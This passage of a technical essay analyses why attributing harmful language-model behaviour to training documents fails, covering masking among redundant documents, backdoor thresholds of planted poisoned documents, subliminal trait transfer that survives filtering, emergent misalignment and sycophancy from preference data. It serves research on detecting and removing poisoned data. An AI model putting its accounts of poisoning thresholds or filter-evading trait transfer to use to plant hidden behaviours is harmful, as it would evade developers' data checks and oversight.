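| 75% | 187.5 | 4% | 0.012 |
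| 80% | 200 | 54% | 0.063 |
| 85% | 212.5 | 99% | 0.006 |
| 95% | 237.5 | all but about 1 in $10^{17}$ | almost 0 |

When models are trained on half the data, the behaviour never appears in practice, and when they are trained on 95% it always does. In both cases the regression has no variation to explain, so it gives every document a weight of zero. It would also predict the behaviour perfectly on new subsets of the same size, so testing on them would not reveal the failure.

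The group is detectable only when the share of training data kept is near 80%, because the threshold of 200 documents is 80% of the 250 planted. An engineer would not know either number in advance. The useful range also narrows as the group grows. With 25,000 planted documents and a threshold of 20,000, keeping 79% or 81% of the data would produce almost no variation in the behaviour. The range would be wider if the threshold varied between training runs. With 250 planted documents and a threshold whose standard deviation was 20, about 3% of models trained on 95% of the data would lack the behaviour.

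For some behaviours, random subsets may be useful only if they contain a very small share of the documents. In the career-advice experiment, a random 5% of the documents was enough to produce the full misalignment rate, so the rate would probably vary little beyond noise between models trained on random halves of that dataset.

Even keeping the right share of the data requires training many models. To separate 250 planted documents from thousands of innocent ones, the difference between models trained with and without a given planted document would need to be about four standard errors. With 80% of the data kept, reaching that would take about 6,300 training runs. A regression that considers all the documents together could need fewer runs, but still far more than is practical for a large model.

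### Averaging over subsets of every size

Data Shapley methods avoid having to choose a share by estimating each document's Shapley value. A document is equally likely to join the training set early or late in a random order, so its Shapley value is its datamodel weight averaged over every share from 0 to 100%. This average includes the range around 80% that is useful in the threshold model.

The average also includes subsets small enough to unmask near-copies. For the ten identical documents in the earlier repetition model, the effect of one copy is:

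- 0.001 when all the others are present
- 0.007 averaged over random halves of the data
- 0.099 averaged over subsets of every size, as in the Shapley value

This takes much more computation, since most subsets provide no information about a particular group. In the threshold model, a planted document changes the outcome in only one random order out of 250. Estimating its value to within 25% would take about 4,000 random orders, each requiring up to one training run per document. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, add that random variation in training makes the values unstable, and that the values describe the average over many models rather than the specific model someone has trained.

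Their alternative, In-Run Data Shapley, divides the credit for each update during a single training run. At every step it asks how $f$ would have changed if the update had used only some of the documents in the current batch. Expanding $f$ to second order, document $m$ in batch $B$ receives

$$\phi_m = -\eta\,\nabla f^\top g_m+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g_m^\top H_f\sum_{j\in B}g_j,$$

where $g_m$ is the document's gradient at that step and $\eta$ the learning rate. The document's total score is the sum over all the steps in which it appears. The second term reduces the credit for a document when similar ones are in the same batch. Leaving it out makes the calculation almost as fast as ordinary training.

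The method gains this efficiency by leaving the original question unanswered. Every step starts from the parameters that the full dataset produced, so the method never estimates what the model would have learned without a document. It also counts interactions between documents only if they share a batch. Wang and colleagues used batches of 16 sequences to train a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, and near-copies scattered through a large corpus would rarely appear in the same batch.

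The scores can still reveal a masked group, because they include early steps when the model had not yet learned the answer. Suppose ten identical documents appear one after another, and each closes half of the remaining gap between the model's output and the answer they teach. The first receives a score of 0.5, the second 0.25 and the tenth 0.001. These add up to 0.999, so the group's total is large. But the scores depend on the order of the documents, even though leaving out any one of them would change the final output by the same 0.001. The sum also doesn't measure the effect of removing all ten, because other documents might then have taught the same answer.

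Wang and colleagues did retrain a model, but to test a different use of the scores. They scored how each part of a training corpus affected performance on held-out text, then removed all the parts with negative scores, about 16% of the corpus. The new model reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. This confirms that the scores can identify a large group of unhelpful data, but not that they find all the documents behind one behaviour. The method also requires an engineer to choose $f$ before training or save intermediate versions of the model, but the engineer may discover a harmful behaviour only after training.

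### Groups defined in advance

Another way to reduce the number of possibilities is to divide the data into groups, such as by source, author or topic, before measuring anything. Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Generalized Group Data Attribution* that measuring every leave-group-out effect for $k$ groups takes only $k+1$ training runs, rather than the $n+1$ needed to measure every leave-one-out effect for $n$ documents.

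Retraining without a whole group accounts for every interaction between its members. Ley and colleagues also adapted faster methods to groups, but these can miss the interactions. They report speedups of 10 to 50 times across the methods they adapted. Their influence function for a group computes a single gradient of the group's total loss, which gives the same score as adding up the members' individual scores.

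Machine unlearning approximates retraining with less compute by training the finished model further to behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) used it to find which group of training images contributed most to a generated image. The models in the paper generate images by gradually removing noise. To remove a group, the method trains a copy of the model to treat noisy images from the group as if they came from the remaining images, while penalising changes in how it handles those remaining images. The group's score is the resulting drop in an estimate of how likely the model is to produce the generated image.

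They checked the method by retraining without each of the ten classes in turn in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of things such as cars and birds. For 2,048 generated images, they compared the class that each method ranked first with the class whose removal mattered most when they retrained.

| Method | Agreement with retraining | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning each class | 72.7% | 2 hours |
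| Combined scores of single images (DAS) | 71.6% | 35 hours |
| Visual similarity | 66.2% | less than a minute |
| Combined scores of single images (D-TRAK) | 60.9% | 31 hours |
| Combined scores of single images (TRAK) | 11.8% | 31 hours |
| Retraining without each class | | 208 hours |

Guessing would give 10% agreement on CIFAR-10. Unlearning was about a hundred times faster than retraining. Combining the scores that DAS gives to single images was almost as accurate as unlearning, so the test gives little evidence that interactions within classes mattered much. In a second test, on artistic styles, unlearning agreed with retraining for 45.6% of images and visual similarity for 33.8%. The results also depend on the unlearning method, and a different one reduced the agreement on CIFAR-10 to 61.9%.

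In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) divided a language model pretraining corpus into 576 regions by sorting web documents into 24 topics and 24 formats. One region, for example, held questions and answers about social life. They scored about 5.7 million documents for their influence on four benchmarks and averaged the scores in each region. The regions that supported SocialIQA, a test of everyday social reasoning, differed from those that supported the other three benchmarks, which covered science and academic knowledge. Documents classed as both literature and customer support had by far the highest average for SocialIQA, but strongly negative averages for two of the others.

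Matlin and colleagues checked the scores by making the model forget the highest-scoring documents on each topic and comparing the damage with that from forgetting random documents on the same topic. Forgetting the high-scoring documents clearly did more damage on SocialIQA, but the evidence for this was weak on one other benchmark and absent on the remaining two. The comparison tests the ranking of documents within a topic, not the effect of removing a whole region. MATS, a research programme that supported the study, reports a later version with two more language models, in which unlearning again had selective effects but the map of influential regions was different.

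Averaging makes noisy scores more stable, but it doesn't undo masking. If every score in a region is close to zero because the documents mask one another, the average will be too. Matlin and colleagues scored each distinct document only once, to avoid counting repeated ones several times. But the model had trained on the repeats, so they could still have lowered one another's scores. An average can also hide a few important documents, since 50 documents make up only 0.5% of a region of 10,000.

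### Groups that are too small or too large

Even exact retraining gives misleading results if the grouping does not match the jointly responsible set. Splitting the ten culprits in the regression example restores the masking:

| How the grouping divides the culprits | Effect of removing one group |
|---|---|
| One group of ten | 0.909 |
| Two groups of five | 0.076 |
| Five groups of two | 0.020 |
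| Ten groups of one | 0.009 |

With two groups of five, either group leaves enough culprits behind to hold the slope near its original value.

A threshold makes the result even more sensitive to the grouping. Suppose the 250 planted documents come equally from five websites, and the engineer retrains without each website in turn. Every removal leaves 200 planted documents, which is just enough to cause the behaviour, so all five effects are zero. If the same documents came equally from four websites instead, every removal would leave fewer than 190 and end the behaviour. All four websites would have an effect of 1, although the planted documents were the same.

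A group that is too large has the opposite problem. If one source contains all 250 planted documents and 99,750 innocent ones, removing it ends the behaviour but makes the innocent documents look responsible too. This resembles swamping, because they are implicated only by being grouped with the planted ones. Deleting the source would discard 399 innocent documents for every planted one.

Dividing the source into smaller groups doesn't necessarily locate the planted documents. If they are spread evenly, each quarter of the source contains about 62 of them, so removing any quarter ends the behaviour and all four look responsible. Each eighth contains about 31, so removing any one eighth has no effect and none looks responsible.

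The engineer can get further by leaving groups out permanently. After each removal that doesn't end the behaviour, the next test starts from the smaller dataset. If a removal does end it, the engineer restores that group and tests smaller parts of it. In the threshold model, this leaves exactly 200 planted documents, each of which now has a leave-one-out effect of 1. Even an efficient search would need roughly 2,000 training runs, and random variation in a few results could lead the engineer to keep or discard the wrong groups. The search would also discard the other 50 planted documents along with the harmless ones, so the engineer would have no reason to suspect those 50.

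## What attribution experiments on harmful behaviour found and could have missed

Most experiments that trace harmful behaviour to training data score each document separately, remove the documents with the highest scores, retrain the model and measure the behaviour again. If the behaviour becomes rarer, the removed documents contributed to it. But a group of masked documents with low scores may still be in the data. Four checks can help find such a group.

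### Four checks for a missed group

- Compare the sum of the removed documents' scores with the effect of removing them and retraining. A much larger real effect suggests that the documents interact.
- Measure how much of the behaviour remains after the removal.
- Rescore the remaining documents. Masked documents gain influence as others like them disappear, and swamped documents lose theirs once all the culprits are gone.
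- Add the removed documents back to a dataset that no longer contains others like them. A document whose removal changed almost nothing may now bring much of the behaviour back.

Suppose an analyst of the earlier regression has found and removed only five of the ten culprits. The checks would give these results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Summed score against real effect | The influence scores predict a fall of 0.041 in the slope, and the real fall is 0.076 |
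| Remaining behaviour | The slope is still 0.833, or 92% of the original |
| Rescoring | The effect of deleting one remaining culprit has risen from 0.009 to 0.033 |
| Adding one culprit back | The slope rises from 0.833 to 0.857 |

The last result looks unimpressive because five culprits are still in the data. Adding one culprit to the 76 clean points would raise the slope from 0 to 0.5. As with Fung's method in regression, adding documents back is informative only if the rest of the data is clean.

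The checks work best together. Behaviour that remains after a removal may have an unrelated cause, and a gap between the summed scores and the real effect may only mean that the scores are inaccurate. The first check can also miss a group completely. In the earlier threshold model, where 200 of the 250 planted documents are enough, removing 50 changes nothing, as their summed leave-one-out effects predict. Rescoring after that removal would identify the other 200.

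Every comparison also needs several training runs, because training is noisy, and a control in which researchers remove the same number of randomly chosen documents. Removing any documents shortens training and changes the order in which the model sees the rest, so the behaviour might change whichever documents they remove.

### Datasets full of bad examples

The career-advice experiment has both safeguards. Paulo and colleagues trained twelve models on each filtered dataset, covering four initialisations and three data orders. Sampling noise alone gives the difference between two conditions a standard error of about one percentage point, and variation between runs adds to this. The five-point drop from removing the highest-scoring fifth is well above the error from sampling noise. The results were similar when they repeated some of the remaining examples to keep the number of updates constant.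 Influence scores also worked on datasets of bad advice about cars and education.

The scores predicted misalignment across the whole ranking. Paulo and colleagues sorted the examples by score, divided them into ten equal groups and trained models on each group alone. Models trained on the top group had a misalignment rate about 20 points higher than those trained on a random tenth of the data, and the rate for the bottom group was about 20 points lower. The rate fell fairly steadily from the top group to the bottom.

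These experiments test the order of the scores rather than their size. Neither scoring method predicts a change in percentage points, so the summed scores can't be compared with the five-point drop. The misalignment rate after the removal was still 40%, down from 45%. The researchers did not rescore the remaining documents to see whether any had become more influential.

Training on small subsets resembles the add-back check, since it adds documents to a model that has seen no other bad advice. The earlier finding that a random 5% is enough to produce the full misalignment rate is strong evidence of redundancy. Training on the 5% with the highest scores produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, and training on the 5% with the lowest scores produced about 20%, compared with less than 5% before fine-tuning.

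Together, the removal and subset experiments show an interaction between training documents. Removing the lowest-scoring fifth from the full dataset raised the misalignment rate, so those examples seem to protect the model there, but such examples cause misalignment when the model is trained on them alone. A single additive score per document cannot represent this change of sign.

Mild advice may dilute the effect of worse advice. One of the lowest-scoring answers suggests practising sales pitches with friends, while one of the highest-scoring tells a job seeker to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. But the difference isn't always so obvious. Answers at both ends of the ranking tell the user not to bother with formal education.

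The most influential group also depends on the model. When Paulo and colleagues recalculated the scores with different seeds of the same model, the rankings correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Correlations between different models were lower, and some were negative. Filtering one model's data with another model's scores still worked, but usually less well.

*Concept Influence* describes similar experiments with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained extreme opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice or mathematical mistakes. The paper's new method measures a document's influence on a direction in the model's internal activations that represents a trait such as "evil", rather than on particular answers. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially reduced the trait in every setting, and the new method worked better than ordinary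 influence functions.

The insecure-code dataset shows that a removal test can understate how much harmful behaviour a group of examples can cause. A model trained on the whole dataset had an evil score of about 1 on a scale of 0 to 100, so removing any group could lower the score by at most about 1. But training only on the examples with the highest influence scores gave a score roughly ten times as high. In the full dataset, this group's effect was hidden by examples that did not resemble it, so this isn't masking as defined here. The risk is similar, though, because the group could become dangerous if an engineer later reused it in another dataset.

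The researchers also scored groups of documents that activated the same feature in a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many features that people can often interpret. Removing groups with high scores reduced the trait, and the new method again beat ordinary influence functions. Documents that share a feature may plausibly be jointly responsible for the trait. However, the method ranks each group by adding up its members' influence, so a group whose members mask one another could still rank low.

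The paper also tests real data, a collection of conversations called OASST1, of which 2–3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that a simple activation-based filter rated safest gave a score of 0.8, with no loss in the ability to follow instructions, so about a sixth of the increase remained. The result is useful for building a safer dataset, but it doesn't identify which of the discarded conversations caused the rest of the increase.

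### A planted cause in reinforcement learning

In the bad-advice experiments, nobody knows the true influence of each example. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, planted a known cause in reinforcement learning to test whether attribution methods could find it. In this kind of training, a model produces several answers to each prompt, called rollouts, and learns to favour those that earn a high reward. Nautiyal gave Qwen2.5-1.5B extra reward for answering the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". Ten supervised examples had already introduced the association.

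In an earlier, closely matched version of the experiment, Nautiyal removed the planted group of specially rewarded rollouts and retrained. The share of test prompts that produced "QZXBT" fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds. Removing the same number of random rollouts did not change the share on any seed. This confirms that the drop came from removing the planted group, not just from training on less data.

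Even so, on one seed the retrained model still gave the planted word on about 65% of the test prompts, which Nautiyal attributes to the ten supervised examples. Someone who scored only the rollouts would have missed those examples, because they belonged to an earlier stage of training.

The attribution methods did poorly in the main experiment. They found the planted rollouts more than four times as often as chance, but so did ranking the training steps by the length of their gradients, which ignores the behaviour. This ranking matched or beat the best attribution method on two of the three seeds. It worked because the training algorithm updates the model only when rollouts for the same prompt earn different rewards, and the planted reward created such differences. The attribution methods had mostly found the steps that updated the model.

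Nautiyal then scored individual rollouts, correcting for each one's fluency under the model. A score of 0.5 means that a method separates rollouts with the behaviour from those without it no better than chance. Gradient similarity scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 on the three seeds. When Nautiyal drew new rollouts from the second model, gradient similarity's score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which was no longer clearly better than chance. The strength of the behaviour ranged from 40% to 100% across seeds with identical settings, so a single run is a poor basis for any conclusion.

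The gradient of the planted word alone gave a more consistent signal, pointing in a modestly similar direction to the target behaviour on all three seeds. This fits the dilution that Yu and colleagues found with invented facts. The experiment did not remove the rollouts that each method ranked highest or test how the scores changed with the number of planted rollouts, so it is better evidence about noise and misleading signals than about masking.

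### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same examples

Removing a masked document has a small effect, but changing what it teaches may have a large one. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, compared these interventions in four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They mainly targeted abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer.

They ranked the fine-tuning examples with influence functions and selected the top and bottom 2.5%. They then deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and rewrote the answers. For comparison, they did the same to random examples and kept the order of the training data fixed.

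Deletion and upweighting had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted. Trying other weights did not help. Rewriting the answers to encourage abstention reliably increased it, and rewriting them to discourage abstention reduced it. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples.

The researchers repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B, using refusal of harmful requests as the target. The table shows the results for the examples that influence functions ranked as most supportive of refusal. Higher values mean safer behaviour.

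| Intervention | Examples | WildJailbreak | DAN | TrustLLM | WildGuard test | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.792 | 0.693 | 0.763 | 0.937 | 0.841 |
| Delete | Top-ranked | 0.784 | 0.667 | 0.738 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| Delete | Random | 0.763 | 0.643 | 0.728 | 0.921 | 0.806 |
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | Top-ranked | 0.880 | 0.750 | 0.803 | 0.952 | 0.859 |
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | Random | 0.795 | 0.673 | 0.758 | 0.917 | 0.844 |
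| Rewrite to discourage refusal | Top-ranked | 0.334 | 0.567 | 0.445 | 0.514 | 0.416 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | Random | 0.346 | 0.520 | 0.573 | 0.677 | 0.631 |

Deleting the top-ranked examples weakened refusal less than deleting random ones on all five tests, the opposite of the expected result, although the differences are small enough to be noise. Rewriting the same examples to encourage refusal improved all five scores, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. On XSTest, which measures this, the score fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

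The ten-culprit regression shows how examples can matter so little when deleted and so much when rewritten. Changing an observation's outcome from $y_i$ to $y_i'$ leaves its position, and therefore the total curvature, unchanged. The slope falls by

$$\frac{x_i\,(y_i-y_i')}{\sum_j x_j^2}.$$

The denominator is the same however many outcomes the analyst changes, so the effects add up exactly. Correcting the culprits' outcomes from 10 to 0, the value on the line through the other points, gives the following:

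| | Effect of deletion on the slope | Effect of correcting the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One culprit | 0.009 | 0.091 |
| All ten culprits | 0.909 | 0.909 |
| The ordinary point | −0.021 | 0 |

Correction avoids both masking and swamping here. Each culprit gets exactly a tenth of the joint effect, and the ordinary point gets nothing because its outcome is already correct. Correction gives a different result from deletion because deleting a culprit only removes evidence for the steep slope, whereas correcting it also adds evidence against that slope.

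But this works only if the analyst knows the correct outcome. With an arbitrary replacement, the effect depends mainly on leverage, and a harmless point in an extreme position would look as important as a harmful one. Luo and colleagues replaced answers with templates written to encourage or discourage the behaviour, so their results measure how far the examples could move the model, not how much the original answers contributed. Rewriting even random examples to discourage refusal lowered the WildJailbreak score to 0.346.

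Masking would explain why deletion had so little effect, but so would inaccurate influence scores. Rescoring the remaining data after a deletion could have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the main experiments did not include this step. The results fit those of Engels and Nanda, who also found that replacing answers worked better than dropping prompts. In both studies, an engineer who tried only deletion would have wrongly concluded that the examples gave little control over the behaviour.

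### Harmful behaviour from preference data

Developers also train models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. A common method, direct preference optimisation, makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Each pair changes the model only slightly, but a pattern across thousands of pairs can produce an unwanted trait.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes one such trait in OLMo 2 7B. Preference training made the model much more likely to comply with harmful requests, but only when the prompt also contained a distractor. The researchers measured this on 120 prompts, with 100 answers to each. They represented the change in behaviour and each training example as vectors of internal activations, ranked the examples by cosine similarity, and tested the ranking by editing the dataset and retraining.

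Like a score without the residual, this similarity avoids masking between near-copies. But it can't distinguish documents that cause the behaviour from documents that only resemble them, so the retraining step is essential.

A later project examined Dolci, the preference dataset for Olmo 3. Ai2, which develops Olmo, said in September 2026 that preference training had improved the model's general abilities but made it more willing to follow harmful requests, such as those framed as fiction. Goodfire traced part of this change to pairs in which the preferred answer complied and the rejected one discouraged compliance. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, training on a corrected dataset improved both safety and performance.

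This worked in practice on data that nobody had poisoned, and the group is easy to understand. The remaining behaviour matters because, if these pairs account for only part of the increase, other pairs or interactions between them may account for the rest. Rescoring the dataset after the correction would show whether pairs that previously looked unimportant had become influential.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tested methods for suppressing traits with a known source. They planted traits such as overconfidence and excessive cheerfulness in 5% of the prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, in both ordinary fine-tuning and preference training. For diffuse traits, filtering out individual tokens was less reliable than changing the reward, the prompt or the model's activations. The planted groups were large and redundant, but because each intervention targeted a trait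 that was already named, the experiment doesn't show whether single-document scores could have been used to find the groups.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users too readily, seems especially diffuse. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the sycophancy rate of Olmo 3 7B more than doubled during preference training. Some of the preference data came from GPT judging which answer was better, and the rest came from delta learning, which pairs a preferred answer from a stronger model with a rejected answer from a weaker one.

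Training only on the GPT-judged pairs produced less than half of the increase in sycophancy. Training only on the delta-learning pairs produced more sycophancy than training on both, so the GPT-judged pairs increased sycophancy when used alone but reduced it when added to the delta-learning pairs. The low-scoring career advice showed the same reversal. Nautiyal cites this work as evidence that sycophancy is too widely spread for an attribution-based filter to remove without discarding much of the dataset.

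### Finding the trait without finding the documents

When a signal is spread over a whole dataset, identifying the trait may be easier than identifying the documents. Rosser and colleagues studied this using Phantom Transfer, a set of poisoned datasets that a teacher model generated, with clean datasets for comparison. The teacher's trait can pass to a student model even after a filter removes every document that obviously displays it. Their method, GradDiff, identified the trait with no prior description of it.

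This helps an engineer who doesn't yet know that anything is wrong, and it avoids part of the problem with noisy scores for single documents. But an engineer who knows that a dataset transmits a trait still doesn't know which documents they would have to remove, or how many. Real datasets also rarely come with a clean counterpart.

Influence scores can sometimes find an effective group even in data that contains no message. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, trained models on lists of uniformly random numbers, without the teacher model that subliminal learning normally uses. They estimated how much each number pushed the model towards naming a particular favourite animal. They then trained a new model on the same lists but skipped the numbers estimated to push away from that animal, which changed the animal the model named.

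The scores were first-order estimates that ignore interactions, but they still found a group with a real joint effect. This supports using additive scores when many small effects combine. However, the numbers that worked best changed with the random seed and the order of the data. The group was specific to one training run, and nobody could have recognised it by reading the documents.

### Tracing a persona to web documents

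Attribution is harder still when the suspected documents come from pretraining. According to one theory of emergent misalignment, models learn harmful personas, such as villains, during pretraining, and fine-tuning on bad examples amplifies them. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) looked for web documents that might have taught these personas.

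They fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, which made 17% to 35% of the models' answers misaligned. They then used sparse autoencoders to find internal features that this training strengthened. When they artificially activated one of these features in Gemma 3 27B without the harmful training, 62% of the model's answers were misaligned. This is good evidence that the feature can control the behaviour.

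For each of 23 such features, they then ranked one million web documents by how strongly each document activated it. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. Fine-tuning on a feature's top 1,000 documents strengthened that feature in 21 of the 23 cases.

But the documents did not reliably reproduce the behaviour. For three of the features, Vetter and colleagues reformatted the retrieved texts as questions and answers, keeping the human-written content. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When they had a language model write new questions and answers based on the same documents, up to 10.4% of answers were misaligned and less than 10% were incoherent. The same procedure with random documents gave 4.0% misaligned answers in the same model, so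 both the content of the retrieved documents and the form of the text seem to have contributed.

This experiment resembles the add-back check, and the human-written documents failed it. But they may still have helped cause the behaviour. The models may have needed both these documents during pretraining and the bad advice during fine-tuning, with neither enough alone. Removing either could then prevent the behaviour, as with the poisoned and clean examples in Clarke and colleagues' German experiment.

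The ranking could also have missed a much larger group. The average activation fell by a factor of 3 to 15 between the top 1,000 documents and the top 30,000. By a rough calculation, even a 15-fold fall would leave the other 29,000 documents with as much total activation as the top 1,000, and a three-fold fall would leave them with about nine times as much. If a persona comes from many weak examples, the model may learn it even without the strongest ones.

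The developers of these models have not published the pretraining data, so no removal experiment was possible. The million documents came from a public corpus that probably resembles that data. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that when a document activates a feature, this doesn't prove that the model learned the feature from that document, and that the direct test would be to add or remove such documents during pretraining. They also used a single random seed.

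### From concentrated datasets to scattered culprits

The table compares the studies' main experiments with the four checks. It leaves out those on preference data and random numbers, which used other kinds of intervention.

| Study | Summed score against real effect | Remaining behaviour | Rescoring after removal | Adding documents back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | Tested the order only | 40% misaligned, down from 45% | No | Partly, by training on subsets alone |
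| *Concept Influence* | Tested the order only | Lower trait scores | No | Partly, by training on subsets alone |
| Nautiyal | No, removed the known group | About 65% on one seed | No | No |
| Luo and colleagues | Tested the direction, with inconsistent results | Little change after deletion | No | No |
| Vetter and colleagues | No removal | No removal | No removal | Human-written texts failed, synthetic ones partly worked |

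The successful removals show that single-document scores carry information about groups. In the career-advice data, removing the 1,180 documents chosen by score had more effect than removing a random 1,180, so masking had clearly not erased the ranking, even though the examples were highly redundant.

One reason may be that some of the scores use cosine similarity, which ignores the length of a gradient and so doesn't shrink when the model has already learned what is in a document. In the ten-culprit regression, which has only one parameter, cosine similarity would give every culprit a score of 1 and the ordinary point a score of −1.

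Success on concentrated data is still weak evidence that a method can find the few documents in a large corpus that cause a harmful behaviour. When every document gives bad advice, any document the method selects contributes to the behaviour, and the method only has to rank the stronger contributors first. In a large corpus, it must also rank the contributors above a vast number of documents that don't contribute.

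The results for the even mixture of good and bad advice in Paulo and colleagues' study show the size of this difference. Of the fifth of examples with the highest influence scores, 96% were bad. That fifth contained about 38% of all the bad examples and 1.6% of the good ones. If the scores worked equally well on a corpus with 250 culprits and a million innocent documents, the same cut-off would select about 96 culprits and 16,000 innocent documents, so more than 99% of the selected documents would be innocent.

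An engineer might be willing to remove 16,000 documents, but 154 culprits would remain. In Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments, 250 planted documents were enough and 100 were not, so it is unclear whether 154 would still cause the behaviour. If they did, removing the 16,000 documents would have no visible effect, and the engineer might wrongly conclude that the 96 culprits correctly identified from their scores had not contributed.

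A direct test would plant harmful groups of different sizes in otherwise clean data. For each size, the experimenters would score every document, then compare models trained on four versions of the data:

- all the documents
- half of the planted group removed
- the whole planted group removed
- as many random documents removed

If masking is the problem, the planted documents' scores should fall as the group grows, even though the effect of removing the whole group does not. If half of the group is removed, the scores of the remaining planted documents should rise. Yu and colleagues varied the group size, but only for harmless invented facts, and they did not test removing half or all of the group.

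Such an experiment would be feasible for fine-tuning. Four group sizes, four versions of the data and twelve runs of each combination would take 192 runs. *DATE-LM* reports that training a model with 8 billion parameters on 5,900 examples takes about 53 minutes on one GPU. At that speed, all the runs would take about a week on one GPU, plus scoring time. The same test in pretraining would take far more compute, and pretraining is where the documents that cause the behaviour are most likely to be scattered among millions that don't.
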